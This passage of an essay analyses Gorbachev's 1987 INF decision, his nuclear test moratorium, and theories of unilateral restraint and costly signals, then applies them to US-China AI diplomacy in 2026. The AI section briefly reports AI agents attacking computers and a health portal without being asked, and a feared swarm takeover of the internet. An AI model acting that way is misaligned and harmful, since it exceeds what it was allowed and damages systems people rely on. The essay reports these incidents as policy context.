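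Marshal Sokolov, the defence minister, reminded the meeting of the British and French missiles. Gorbachev replied that Sokolov was "losing the political perspective", since there would be no war with Britain or France whether or not the Soviet missiles were removed. Shevardnadze wanted a decision soon. He said that the French and Soviet nuclear tests had weakened trust and that "we have to compensate with something." The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, objected that the Europeans had supported the renewal of testing. Shevardnadze answered that it was France that had supported it.

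Gorbachev then summed up by saying that the Soviet Union was "doomed" to do business with the United States and should not base its policy on illusions such as an economic crisis of capitalism. He added that the new tests were working against them: "Therefore let's untie the package." He thought of making a statement in mid-March and called it "our response to public opinion". He made it on 28 February instead, two days after the meeting.

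The National Security Archive's commentary makes the meeting sound more orderly than the notes do. It says that Gorbachev argued strongly for the decision and that every member spoke in favour, including Sokolov. But the notes record only an objection from Sokolov, and Gorbachev argued on both sides. The commentary is more persuasive when it suggests that the leaders had probably taken a preliminary decision in the Walnut Room before the session. In that case Gromyko's proposal may have been arranged, and it would have suited Gorbachev to have a veteran of the old foreign policy propose the concession. Zubok places Gromyko among the supporters of arms control who shared the military's concerns, which also made him a useful person to propose it. It is also quite possible that Gromyko meant what he said, since he had told the Politburo in October that deploying the SS-20 had been an error.

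The notes also cast some doubt on the explanation of the decision given by Savranskaya and Blanton, who argue that Gorbachev's fear of SDI as a weapon for a first strike from space had faded by early 1987, partly because of Velikhov and Sagdeev and partly because two summits had built trust. On 26 February he still valued the SS-20 as a way of slowing SDI, and he accused the Americans of using the talks to win time for the programme. In September he was still writing to Reagan about "strategic offensive weapons in space". He had told his colleagues to "stop being afraid of SDI" as early as March 1986, but he seems never to have stopped completely himself. He untied the package while still worried about SDI, which suggests he had decided that a treaty was worth more than the leverage.

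### Persuasion, publicity or deadlock

Gorbachev's remarks on 26 February contain very little trace of the activists' arguments, though one would expect some if activists had persuaded him on the merits. No one in the notes mentions the forum, Sakharov, the scientists or a peace movement. For expert advice, Gorbachev asked for quarterly reports from Soviet institutes. The foreigners he named as wanting to work with him were Thatcher, Kohl and Mitterrand, whose governments had supported the American deployment.

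The absence of the forum from these notes doesn't prove much. The notes, which come from the Gorbachev Foundation's archive, are a summary, not a transcript, and could easily have left out an allusion to it. At one point the note-taker writes only that Ligachev "defends his position". The foundation's Russian edition of Politburo notes compresses other meetings in the same way, reducing a speech of May 1987 to the remark that the speaker was defending the rights of the ministries. The Politburo had also met on 23 February, so members may already have heard all these arguments before the 26th. Even if Sakharov had moved Gorbachev, Gorbachev would hardly have said so to Ligachev and the defence minister, and would have used arguments that worked on them instead.

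These notes are probably accurate about what Gorbachev said, though not necessarily complete. His foundation might also want to protect his reputation, but the notes do little for it. They show him trying to trade the missiles for a deal on Afghanistan and treating disarmament as a contest for public opinion.

Gorbachev and Ligachev refer to public opinion four times between them in the discussion. Dobrynin said that the decision was mainly political but also mattered for propaganda. They saw Western opinion as something to win over and then use against Washington, not as advice to follow, but the movements still played a part. The Soviet leaders thought that a nuclear explosion in Kazakhstan would lose them support in Western Europe and that they had to offset it with a concession on missiles. They could only think so because many West Europeans cared about nuclear weapons, and the movements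 had spent years making them care. The participants had no reason to ask how much of that feeling the movements had created and how much came from fear of the weapons themselves.

The wish for good publicity explains the date of the decision better than the decision itself. Moscow could have offset the bad impression of the tests with another gesture, such as the cut of 1,000 heavy missiles that Gorbachev proposed, or with warmer words. It chose to separate the intermediate-range missiles because the talks had stalled and this concession was the most likely to restart them. Gorbachev's first sentence was about the dead end in Geneva, Gromyko offered his suggestion as a way to a partial agreement, and Yakovlev had based his memorandum on the shortage of time.

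Supporters of Western firmness can fairly say that it produced the deadlock, since the Americans had refused the package and waited. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988), a staff paper for the senators considering the treaty, states that "US persistence and Alliance solidarity were the main reasons for this success." The Politburo notes support the claim about persistence. They also support the argument that the Pershings gave the West something to trade, because Gorbachev was still working out how to get them removed. They give less support to the claim about solidarity, because Gorbachev closed the meeting by talking about pulling the West European leaders out of what he called their American complex.

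But the Soviet government could have responded to the deadlock without conceding anything. In 1983 its delegation had walked out, and on 26 February Gorbachev was ready to shut down the current rounds and start afresh if the Americans kept stalling. He conceded because he wanted agreements more than his predecessors had, and because he did not believe that the missiles protected the country from anything likely to happen. His reply to Sokolov about Britain and France sums up this new thinking. Gromyko and Ligachev, who were not new thinkers, supported separating the missiles for a more traditional reason, as a propaganda gain that involved no military loss. His colleagues' readiness to take this step is a reason not to treat it as Gorbachev's personal achievement, at least at this stage. His authority was needed for the further concessions that spring on the SS-23 and the Asian missiles,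 which many of them disliked.

On this evidence, the deadlock best explains why Moscow decided on a separate missile deal, and the test explains why it did so that week. Activists may have helped persuade Gorbachev, but mainly by reinforcing the case for separation, which he had already heard from the American government and Kissinger's delegation by the time Sakharov spoke. Gorbachev would very probably have made the same decision if the forum had never met. His later statement that his talks with activists there shaped the decision deserves some weight because the decision was his, but he made the statement long afterwards, and the records from that week do not support it.

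Yakovlev's calculation was wrong in one respect. He had recommended the separate treaty as a step towards a larger one on strategic weapons before Reagan left office, but Gorbachev did not get that larger treaty from Reagan. In April 1987 Gorbachev softened his demand about the laboratory, telling Shultz that he would accept a wider definition of permitted testing. In May Reagan retreated from the positions he had taken at Reykjavik, instructing his negotiators to offer to stay in the ABM Treaty for seven years instead of ten.

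### Why Washington could not easily refuse

In his statement of 28 February, Gorbachev agreed to settle the missiles separately, as the Reagan administration had urged since Reykjavik. The administration had proposed zero in 1981, and Gorbachev had already agreed to zero in Europe. On 4 March the American negotiators presented a draft treaty in Geneva.

Shultz saw most clearly how much damage a refusal would do, and called it "political dynamite". He believed that military strength and diplomacy had to go together. The historian Stephan Kieninger, who quotes him on this point ("These are not alternative ways of going about things"), finds the same principle in the dual-track decision. For six years allied governments had told their voters that the American missiles were coming because the Soviet ones were there. If the Soviet Union offered to remove its missiles and Washington kept its own,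 those governments would have to explain what the Pershings were for. Many officials valued them as a tie to the United States, but that was not the reason they had given the public.

Shultz also had a less defensive reason to favour a missile deal. When Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in January 1986, Shultz told his sceptical arms control officials that Reagan liked the idea and that it was "a political hot button". He added that it could be a plus for the United States, since the Soviet Union was a superpower only because of its nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. By that reasoning, a deal that removed more Soviet missiles than American ones was attractive whoever had asked for it.

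Reagan still had at least two respectable excuses to refuse a deal. In the February directive he had called compliance with past agreements "an essential prerequisite" for new ones, and had listed Soviet violations, including a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that breached the ABM Treaty. The radar was still there when he signed the INF Treaty. In April the Senate passed a resolution urging Shultz not to go to Moscow, because of allegations that Marine guards at the American embassy had been involved in espionage. Those allegations later proved to rest on false confessions. Reagan used neither excuse, and Shultz made the trip. Kieninger writes that Reagan saw zero as the ideal outcome, because it would remove the Euromissiles rather than just control their growth.

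The movements have a stronger claim to credit here than in Moscow, because Shultz feared retreating from the zero option in front of the West European public. The marches of 1983 were long over, but withdrawing the offer would have given campaigners proof that Washington had never meant it.

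## The Soviet test moratorium and what makes restraint credible

The Soviet nuclear test of 26 February 1987, which gave the Politburo a reason to hurry its decision on the missiles, also ended a unilateral moratorium. Gorbachev had begun it on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and kept to it for almost nineteen months while the United States went on testing. Moscow offered restraint and Washington refused, whereas people who say that a rival will never slow down usually imagine their own country making the offer and being refused.

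### Almost nineteen months without a test

Gorbachev first proposed that both countries stop nuclear testing. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, traces the proposal to a letter he sent Reagan on 10 June 1985. On 28 July he wrote again to say that the Soviet Union would stop testing alone until 1 January 1986, and for longer if the United States stopped too. He announced this publicly the next day.

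American campaigners may have contributed to the idea. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* reports a statement by Tass, the Soviet news agency, that Moscow had agreed to a halt at the urging of the Center for Defense Information, an arms control group in Washington. The group did have contact with Moscow, as Ambassador Dobrynin delivered the Soviet reply in person. But Tass had an obvious interest in naming an American sponsor. Even the group's deputy director, a retired admiral, found the Soviet wording "troublesome" because it left unclear whether the halt depended on Washington.

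The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* describes the extensions up to August 1986, and later reports cover the rest.

| Date | Soviet step | American response |
|---|---|---|
| July 1985 | Halt from 6 August to the end of the year | Invitation to measure a test in Nevada |
| December 1985 | Offer to admit inspectors if Washington joined | Reagan decided that testing had to continue |
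| January 1986 | Extension to 31 March, as part of the abolition plan | Reply on intermediate-range missiles alone |
| March 1986 | Extension until the next American test | Test on 10 April |
| May 1986 | Extension to 6 August, after Chernobyl | More tests |
| August 1986 | Extension to 1 January 1987 | State Department refused again |
| December 1986 | Warning that restraint could not last | Test on 3 February 1987 |

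The halt nearly ended in April 1986, when Tass announced, the day after the American test, that Moscow no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium. But the Soviet Union did not test, and Gorbachev renewed the commitment after the Chernobyl accident. In a statement that December, the Soviet Union said the United States had carried out 24 tests since the halt began, four of them unannounced, and warned that Moscow "cannot show unilateral restraint indefinitely" (Los Angeles Times, 1986). Bidgood and Revill, using American government records, put the number of American tests over the whole period at more than 20.

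### Why Washington refused

Reagan's best-known objection was that Moscow gave up nothing by halting its tests. In August 1985 he told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests; they don't have any more to do", so a mutual halt would stop the United States from catching up. Some American officials believed that Moscow had run unusually many tests just before it stopped. NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet* reports that Reagan said he would join a permanent ban once the United States had matched the Soviet Union militarily, but a White House spokesman quickly added that the president was not proposing anything new.

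This charge was much stronger in August 1985 than a year later. A burst of tests might keep weapons designers busy for some months, but it hardly explains how Moscow went a year and a half without testing. A better version of the charge concerns the two countries' building programmes. The United States was midway through a modernisation begun in 1981, while the Soviet one had slowed down. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces whom Bidgood and Revill cite, finds that Moscow started only one new strategic programme in the 1980s. A halt would therefore have interrupted more American work than Soviet work. Richard Gephardt, a Democratic congressman who wanted the halt, argued that it would favour the United States because American weapons were already more accurate. Both could have been right, because a country can be ahead and still have more to lose by stopping.

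Experience also made officials suspicious. Nikita Khrushchev declared a unilateral halt to testing in 1958, then abruptly resumed in 1961. Jack Matlock recalled that many in the Reagan administration were determined "never to be taken in again." Von Hippel and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from the same episode. President Eisenhower joined Khrushchev's halt after five months, and they think the halt ultimately helped produce the 1963 treaty that banned all tests except those underground.

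Washington publicly stressed verification. In a statement of 19 December 1985, the White House noted that Reagan had invited Soviet experts to the Nevada test site with any instruments they thought necessary (Reagan Library, 1985). Two weeks earlier, Gorbachev had offered to let American inspectors into the Soviet Union if the United States joined the halt. Time reported that the administration, which had dismissed the moratorium as propaganda, suddenly began to listen, because Moscow had refused such visits for 25 years.

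Reagan's decision that month shows that verification was not the main obstacle. In his directive of 23 December, he said that as long as the United States and its allies relied on nuclear weapons for their security, "we will have to conduct nuclear tests." Neither inspections nor further Soviet sacrifices could have met that objection. SDI made refusal even more certain, because part of the programme was an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which engineers could not develop without tests. Some officials suspected that Gorbachev had designed the halt to obstruct SDI. Their suspicion had some basis, since a Soviet paper prepared for Reykjavik discussed how limits on testing could hold back American work on such weapons.

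The way Gorbachev made the offer also counted against it. Robert McFarlane passed on to Reagan the view that it was a "grandstand call". Matlock later explained that announcing a proposal publicly while delivering it officially was "typical Soviet procedure when no agreement is expected." But the Americans were no less concerned with publicity. After receiving Gorbachev's letter, they rushed out their Nevada invitation just before his public announcement, as a "counter to the Soviet ploy". Tass dismissed the invitation as a distraction.

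### The vote in the House

The moratorium was better received in Congress. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to ban American tests above one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) for a year. The Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Atom Test Moratorium* (1986) reported this margin and term, and Voteview's database entry, *Key Vote 99th Congress > House > Vote 726*, confirms both. The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Test Ban* gives the same margin but a term of nine months, probably by mistake.

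Neither chamber had passed a binding test ban before. The Senate's resolution the previous day, approved by 64 to 35, was non-binding. The House measure would have taken effect on 1 January 1987, but only if the Soviet Union continued its own halt and accepted monitoring equipment at its test sites. The president could ignore the ban if Moscow refused any of the terms. The House was therefore asking the United States to match Soviet restraint rather than stop testing alone. Two hundred Democrats and 34 Republicans voted for the measure, and 31 Democrats voted against it.

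The measure depended on Gorbachev's halt to testing, since without it the United States would have had nothing to match. Les Aspin, the moderate Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, presented the amendment as a test of Soviet sincerity, saying, "Let's call the cards on them." Von Hippel and colleagues say that Moscow's decision to admit American seismologists had a dramatic effect in the House. They also say that Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who had attended the Moscow workshop where the scientists planned the visit, worked on the measure with Representative Edward Markey. They have a stake in the story, but the terms of the amendment support their account.

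Many Democrats would have wanted to restrain Reagan anyway, because they thought he was reluctant to negotiate and he was threatening to exceed the SALT II limits. One Republican accused Aspin of supporting the amendment to placate the liberals on his committee. The movements had also been lobbying Congress for years. Gorbachev's halt to testing gave these critics a specific proposal and an answer to the charge that they were asking for one-sided disarmament.

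The House gave up the test ban two months later. It had attached the ban and other arms control demands to legislation needed to keep the government running. On 2 October Reagan asked Congress not to undercut him before Reykjavik, and the Democrats settled on 10 October, the day before the summit opened. According to the Los Angeles Times' *THE REYKJAVIK SUMMIT*, they feared Reagan would blame them if the talks failed. House Speaker Thomas O'Neill admitted that he had conceded because Congress "cannot sit at the bargaining table in Iceland", as a White House press summary in the Reagan Library (1986) records.

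In return, Reagan promised to ask the Senate to ratify two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions. He said he would seek talks on a complete ban once they were in force with adequate verification. This was less than the Senate had requested in a non-binding resolution, and Reagan's spokesman acknowledged that it did not substantially change American policy. The Senate did not approve the two treaties until 1990.

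The Soviet halt ended the following winter, but a majority in the House still supported limits on testing. When the United States tested on 3 February 1987, House Democrats unanimously passed a resolution of protest. Later that year the House approved the one-kiloton limit again, by 234 to 187, on condition that Moscow resume its halt. Congress then dropped the limit shortly before the Washington summit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Arms Funding Issues Resolved*. In April 1988 the House passed a third version, by 214 to 186. Over the three votes the majority fell from 79 to 28, which may mean that an active Soviet halt had won some votes, although the terms and the circumstances had changed too.

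Congress forced a stop to American testing in October 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Gorbachev's moratorium and the movements' lobbying had won a majority in the House on testing, but had not won over the Senate or the president. Their influence was weakest just before summits, when Reagan could say that pressure on him would help Moscow.

### Osgood's small steps

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, had worked out a theory of such unilateral moves 25 years earlier. He explained it to Tocsin, a Harvard student group, in a talk that the student newspaper reported in *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He said that in an arms race, each side responds in kind to the other's moves. He found this encouraging, because governments that respond so reliably to threats might also respond to restraint.

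Charles Osgood developed Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT, in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. One country takes a conciliatory step without waiting for a deal. As the Belfer Center explains, the step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country's security. The government announces it publicly beforehand as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the other side to reciprocate in some form. It continues the policy for a considerable time even if the other side doesn't reciprocate at once. If the rival responds, the government can take a larger step.

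Gorbachev's moratorium followed much of this plan. He announced it in advance, explained its purpose, invited a response and kept it going for more than a year without one. He was less flexible than Osgood recommended, because he wanted Washington to stop all testing too, although it could have reciprocated in other ways. The Nevada invitation was at least a small conciliatory step, but Moscow treated it as a trick.

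The political scientist Alan Collins has made the main case for reading Gorbachev this way, though he allows that Gorbachev may have used the strategy unconsciously. In a 1998 article that Bidgood and Revill quote, he argues that Moscow's persistence despite American resistance "did begin to dismantle Western suspicion." Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman concluded that the moratorium improved the Soviet image among the American public, the allies and a few members of the administration. The moratorium also helped revive negotiations on testing. American and Soviet experts met six times in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987, and that September the two governments agreed to begin full negotiations.

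But Osgood's scheme depends on how the other side explains the concessions it receives. In *Reply*, a response to a critic, Collins (1999) says the Reagan administration seemed intent on pocketing Soviet concessions, which it attributed to its own toughness. A government that thinks this way will respond to restraint by keeping up the pressure. If American officials concluded from the missile talks that toughness worked, they had some evidence for it, since Moscow conceded a great deal while they waited.

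The critic, Jason Ralph, accepts in *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999) that GRIT helped to end the military conflict, but says the Cold War was about more than the military balance. By Collins's account, he also suggested that Washington held back because it doubted Gorbachev's ability to carry out his aims, not the aims themselves. Collins replied that doubts about the aims were real and lasted longer in the United States than in Europe. The American records support Collins, at least for the first year of the moratorium. Officials who called it a ploy were questioning Gorbachev's intentions much more than his prospects of staying in office.

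Osgood's rule about public announcement also looks doubtful, because in 1985 the publicity convinced Matlock that Gorbachev did not expect agreement. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush, whom Bidgood describes elsewhere as a practitioner of GRIT, decided to withdraw or destroy thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. He sent someone to brief Gorbachev, then telephoned him, and only then announced the decision on television. Gorbachev answered eight days later with a list of Soviet cuts. Bidgood and Revill recommend private notice for this reason, but they admit that it may not have made the difference. By 1991 the two leaders knew and trusted each other, and both countries had finished modernising their arsenals.

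### Kydd's costly signals

The political scientist Andrew Kydd asked a narrower question in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000): if two governments both want to cooperate but neither can be sure of the other, how can one of them prove that it is trustworthy? Saying so is not enough, because an untrustworthy government would say the same. A trustworthy government needs to send a costly signal, which is an act that a hostile government would be unlikely to take.

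Kydd's central result is that two trustworthy governments can reassure each other if trustworthy governments are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. A government that hopes to take advantage of the other side will risk less because it has less to gain from mutual restraint. A concession is therefore evidence of trustworthiness only if it is too risky for an untrustworthy government to make, but not so risky that a trustworthy one would also refuse.

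Scholars disagree about whether concessions of the right size usually exist. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, describe the two camps. Offensive realists argue that governments have to assume the worst about one another, so even two peaceful countries will end up competing. Their opponents think a peaceful government should always be able to find a concession big enough to be believed but still safe to make.

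Kydd argues that Gorbachev's efforts succeeded only when he made major sacrifices, such as withdrawing from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe. By this standard, the moratorium began as a poor signal. Moscow could resume testing whenever it liked, and if it really had just finished a series of tests, it was giving up very little. Osgood's advice to take small, reversible steps has the same problem, because those are the steps that an insincere rival can most easily take.

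The moratorium became harder to sustain as it went on, however. Every American test increased whatever advantage the United States was gaining, and Gorbachev had to defend his policy at home. When he extended the halt on 18 August 1986, the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored foreign media for the American government, noted that he made unusual efforts to justify it to the Soviet public. Its analysis suggested that such unilateral moves were puzzling people at home and that he might face pressure to resume testing (FBIS, 1986). A leader who takes that risk for a year gives his opponents stronger evidence of his intentions than one who stops for five months after a busy summer of testing. Osgood and Kydd can be reconciled here, since a gesture that requires little sacrifice at first can require much more if a leader persists with it.

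Kydd's examples fit the end of the Cold War better than they fit the INF Treaty. Reagan signed the treaty in 1987, but Soviet troops did not finish leaving Afghanistan until 1989, the year Eastern Europe broke free. He did not need that much proof of Soviet intentions, because the treaty provided for inspections. To get the treaty, Gorbachev also made bigger concessions than the test halt, including giving up the Oka missile and accepting inspections.

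### A worked example

A small calculation shows how a rival's signal and protest at home might work together. The numbers are invented. Suppose a government has to decide whether to match a rival's halt. Mutual restraint is worth +4 to it. Holding back while the rival cheats is worth −6, and racing is worth 0. Let p be the probability that the rival is sincere and will reciprocate. The expected value of restraint is then

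4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6.

Protest adds a political cost, c, to refusing, so that refusal is worth −c. Restraint pays when 10p − 6 is greater than −c, which means when

p > (6 − c)/10.

Without protest, the government needs to be more than 60 per cent sure of its rival. If c = 2, it needs to be more than 40 per cent sure.

Suppose the government starts out very distrustful, with p = 0.2, and the rival then stops testing. This is a weak signal if 90 per cent of sincere rivals would stop and so would 30 per cent of insincere ones. Out of 100 possible rivals, 18 of the 20 sincere ones and 24 of the 80 insincere ones would stop, so the chance that a rival who has stopped is sincere is 18 out of 42, or 0.43. If stopping required so great a sacrifice that only 5 per cent of insincere rivals would do it, just four of the 80 would stop, and p would rise to 18 out of 22, or 0.82.

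| Rival's signal | p | Without protest (threshold 0.6) | With protest, c = 2 (threshold 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Weak | 0.43 | Refuse | Restrain |
| Strong | 0.82 | Restrain | Restrain |

A strong signal persuades the government by itself. In the middle row, the weak signal and the protest persuade it together, though neither would alone. The model assumes that protests and signals combine in this way, by putting p and c into the same inequality, so it does not prove that they do. Different numbers would also give different results.

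The model also helps to explain why repeating a halt might matter. If the rival renews its halt, and 30 per cent of the insincere rivals that stopped the first time would do the same, p rises from 0.43 to 0.69, which passes the threshold without any protest. But this holds only if the renewal is new evidence of sincerity. A rival with no nuclear tests planned could renew its halt as often as it liked without the government learning anything from it.

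The Reagan administration does not fit the example well, because it did not value mutual restraint at +4. It believed that it had to test as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, so it would have refused a halt even with a rival it trusted completely. A signal can't sway such a government by raising p, but it can still raise c by making refusal harder to defend at home. The House vote suggests that Gorbachev's halt did this. Reykjavik then lowered c again, because the Democrats now risked the blame instead.

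Refusal may also be more attractive than it is in the example, because the United States could keep testing while Moscow did not, and that was presumably worth something to Washington. If racing against a restrained rival is worth +2 instead of 0, the threshold with protest rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and the weak signal no longer succeeds.

The middle row should also worry campaigners. At p = 0.43, the government expects restraint to be worth about −1.7, and accepts it only because protest has made refusal worth −2. Protest has therefore pushed the government into a choice it expects to lose from. That is good if the protesters understand the dangers of racing better than the government does, and bad if they don't.

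Protest can also weaken the signal itself. The FBIS analysts thought that Gorbachev's address of August 1986, ten days after the House vote, was aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. An insincere leader gains more from an empty gesture when there are more such critics. If protest raised the share of insincere rivals willing to make the gesture from 30 to 40 per cent, p would reach only 0.36, and the government would refuse even with c = 2. Campaigners can guard against this by asking, as the House did in 1986, for a halt that the other side has to open to inspection.

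## Whether China has signalled restraint on AI

Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests gave the House of Representatives a Soviet halt to match. A Chinese equivalent would be just as useful to campaigners for an AI pause, especially if it constrained Chinese laboratories and foreigners could verify it. Chinese leaders have talked about the risks of AI since 2023, and in 2026 they agreed to a dialogue with Washington about them. But by Kydd's standard, a signal is persuasive only if a hostile government would be unlikely to send it, and very little of what China has done meets that standard.

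### Geneva and after

At Woodside, California, in 2023, President Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel for AI. The talks that followed in Geneva in May 2024 went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. The delegation soon turned to American export controls, which Beijing saw as another attempt to hold China back.

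Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave two explanations. He said Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also said they were less preoccupied than Americans with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Losing control of such a system therefore seemed a remote problem to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that Beijing is as uninterested in AGI or as ignorant of its risks as it claims. Both men worked for the government whose proposals had failed, so they had some reason to blame the other side.

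It matters which explanation is right, because a government that thinks a danger is imaginary may change its mind when it sees evidence, but one that suspects a trap will want to see the other side give something up.

Beijing gave up little in its AI diplomacy over the next eighteen months. In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, where neither government was likely to want it. A year later Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which Chinese officials said could have its headquarters in Shanghai. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* quotes him as saying that it would make AI a "public good for the international community". In 2025 China's delegation to the OPCW, the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, listed this proposal alongside several others, including a plan to help other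 countries develop AI capabilities, and objected to a few countries monopolising the technology. These initiatives would spread AI more widely and increase China's influence over the rules, and a government determined to win the race could readily propose all of them.

In spring 2026 Beijing's attitude seems to have changed somewhat. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos, a new Anthropic model with an unprecedented ability to break into computer systems, had alarmed both governments. That alarm prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May. On the flight home Trump said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to a report on the trading site MEXC. If the officials are right, alarm over Mythos did more to interest Beijing in the subject than the American delegation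 had done in Geneva.

### Amodei's essay and Beijing's reply

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

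Amodei's plan has three steps. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei did not propose to stop training models, and he wanted to slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

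He would therefore slow down only as far as the American lead over China allows. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he accepts this limit on any pacing among the democracies. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, describes the four levels of agreement with China that he has in mind, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. In the meantime, he would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, tighten security at American laboratories and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a better one.

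Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Reports differ on whether he was rejecting a slowdown or only the essay's treatment of China. His remarks quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* favour the second reading, because he criticised confrontation and did not mention the pace of research, but they contain no offer to slow down. The state-run newspaper Global Times was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

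Beijing had some reason to be irritable. Days before the essay appeared, three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models, and the Chinese commerce ministry had called the charge groundless. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster had also said in late August that, before any substantive talks, Washington must prove that American AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Amodei's evaluators would go a small way towards meeting this condition, but they would rest on a company's promise rather than a rule. The condition is a bargaining position and does not commit China to anything.

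Amodei's proposal seems to give Beijing no more reason to trust American restraint than China's statements give Washington to trust Chinese restraint, because the United States would risk little by adopting it. The country would slow down only as far as it could without losing its lead, while trying to widen that lead by other means, and a US government bent on dominance could endorse the same plan. The evaluators are a real burden on the companies, but they could reassure Beijing only if they reported to it or to somebody it trusts. Trump did not accept even this limited slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

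### The dialogue and the incident channel

Xi went to Washington later that month for a three-day summit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that both governments said afterwards that they had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and would establish a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

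In September Beijing agreed to a channel for AI incidents while export controls were still in force. This agreement achieved more than the Geneva talks, where the Chinese delegation had wanted to discuss the export controls instead of runaway AI.

The agreement alone required very little of China, but using the channel could require more. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger for a notification would be an AI agent that broke into websites or other online resources in either country. The two governments would first need domestic rules requiring their major companies to report serious accidents, and would then have to agree on which accidents were serious enough to report to each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

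The incidents that drew most attention in 2026 were American. They included the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face that had worried Amodei and an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal. So for now, China would mainly use the channel to learn about American incidents. Beijing would tell Washington much more about its intentions if it used the channel to report a dangerous failure at a Chinese laboratory, since it would be admitting a weakness to a rival that might exploit it. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well the two sides protect such sensitive information.

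Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. He is probably right about 2026. Even with decades of earlier arms control to build on, Gorbachev and Reagan needed two summits and much failure before they agreed on one class of missile.

There are also signs of discussion below the top leadership. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security, asks in an article when developers should slow or halt training. The head of the ministry has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Liu's question is much closer to what pause campaigners want than anything Xi has said, and someone at such an institute is unlikely to raise it carelessly.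 But an article does not require the Chinese government to give anything up, and the government can disown it. Soviet advisers had access to the idea of common security for about three years before a general secretary acted on it.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Xi and Trump met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions again. The new rules also covered data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power, and Beijing threatened to retaliate, according to The Business Times' *Xi warns against 'rampant' protectionism ahead of Trump talks*.

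Xi nevertheless said at the meeting that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to prevent security risks from AI and keep it always under human control. This is the version of his remarks issued by Xinhua, the state news agency, and carried by Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, though he also thought the technology needed careful watching.

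The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. He presented this as a major result of the trip, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump telling a reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". That is Trump's account of Xi's view, and Xinhua's version of Xi's remarks does not go as far.

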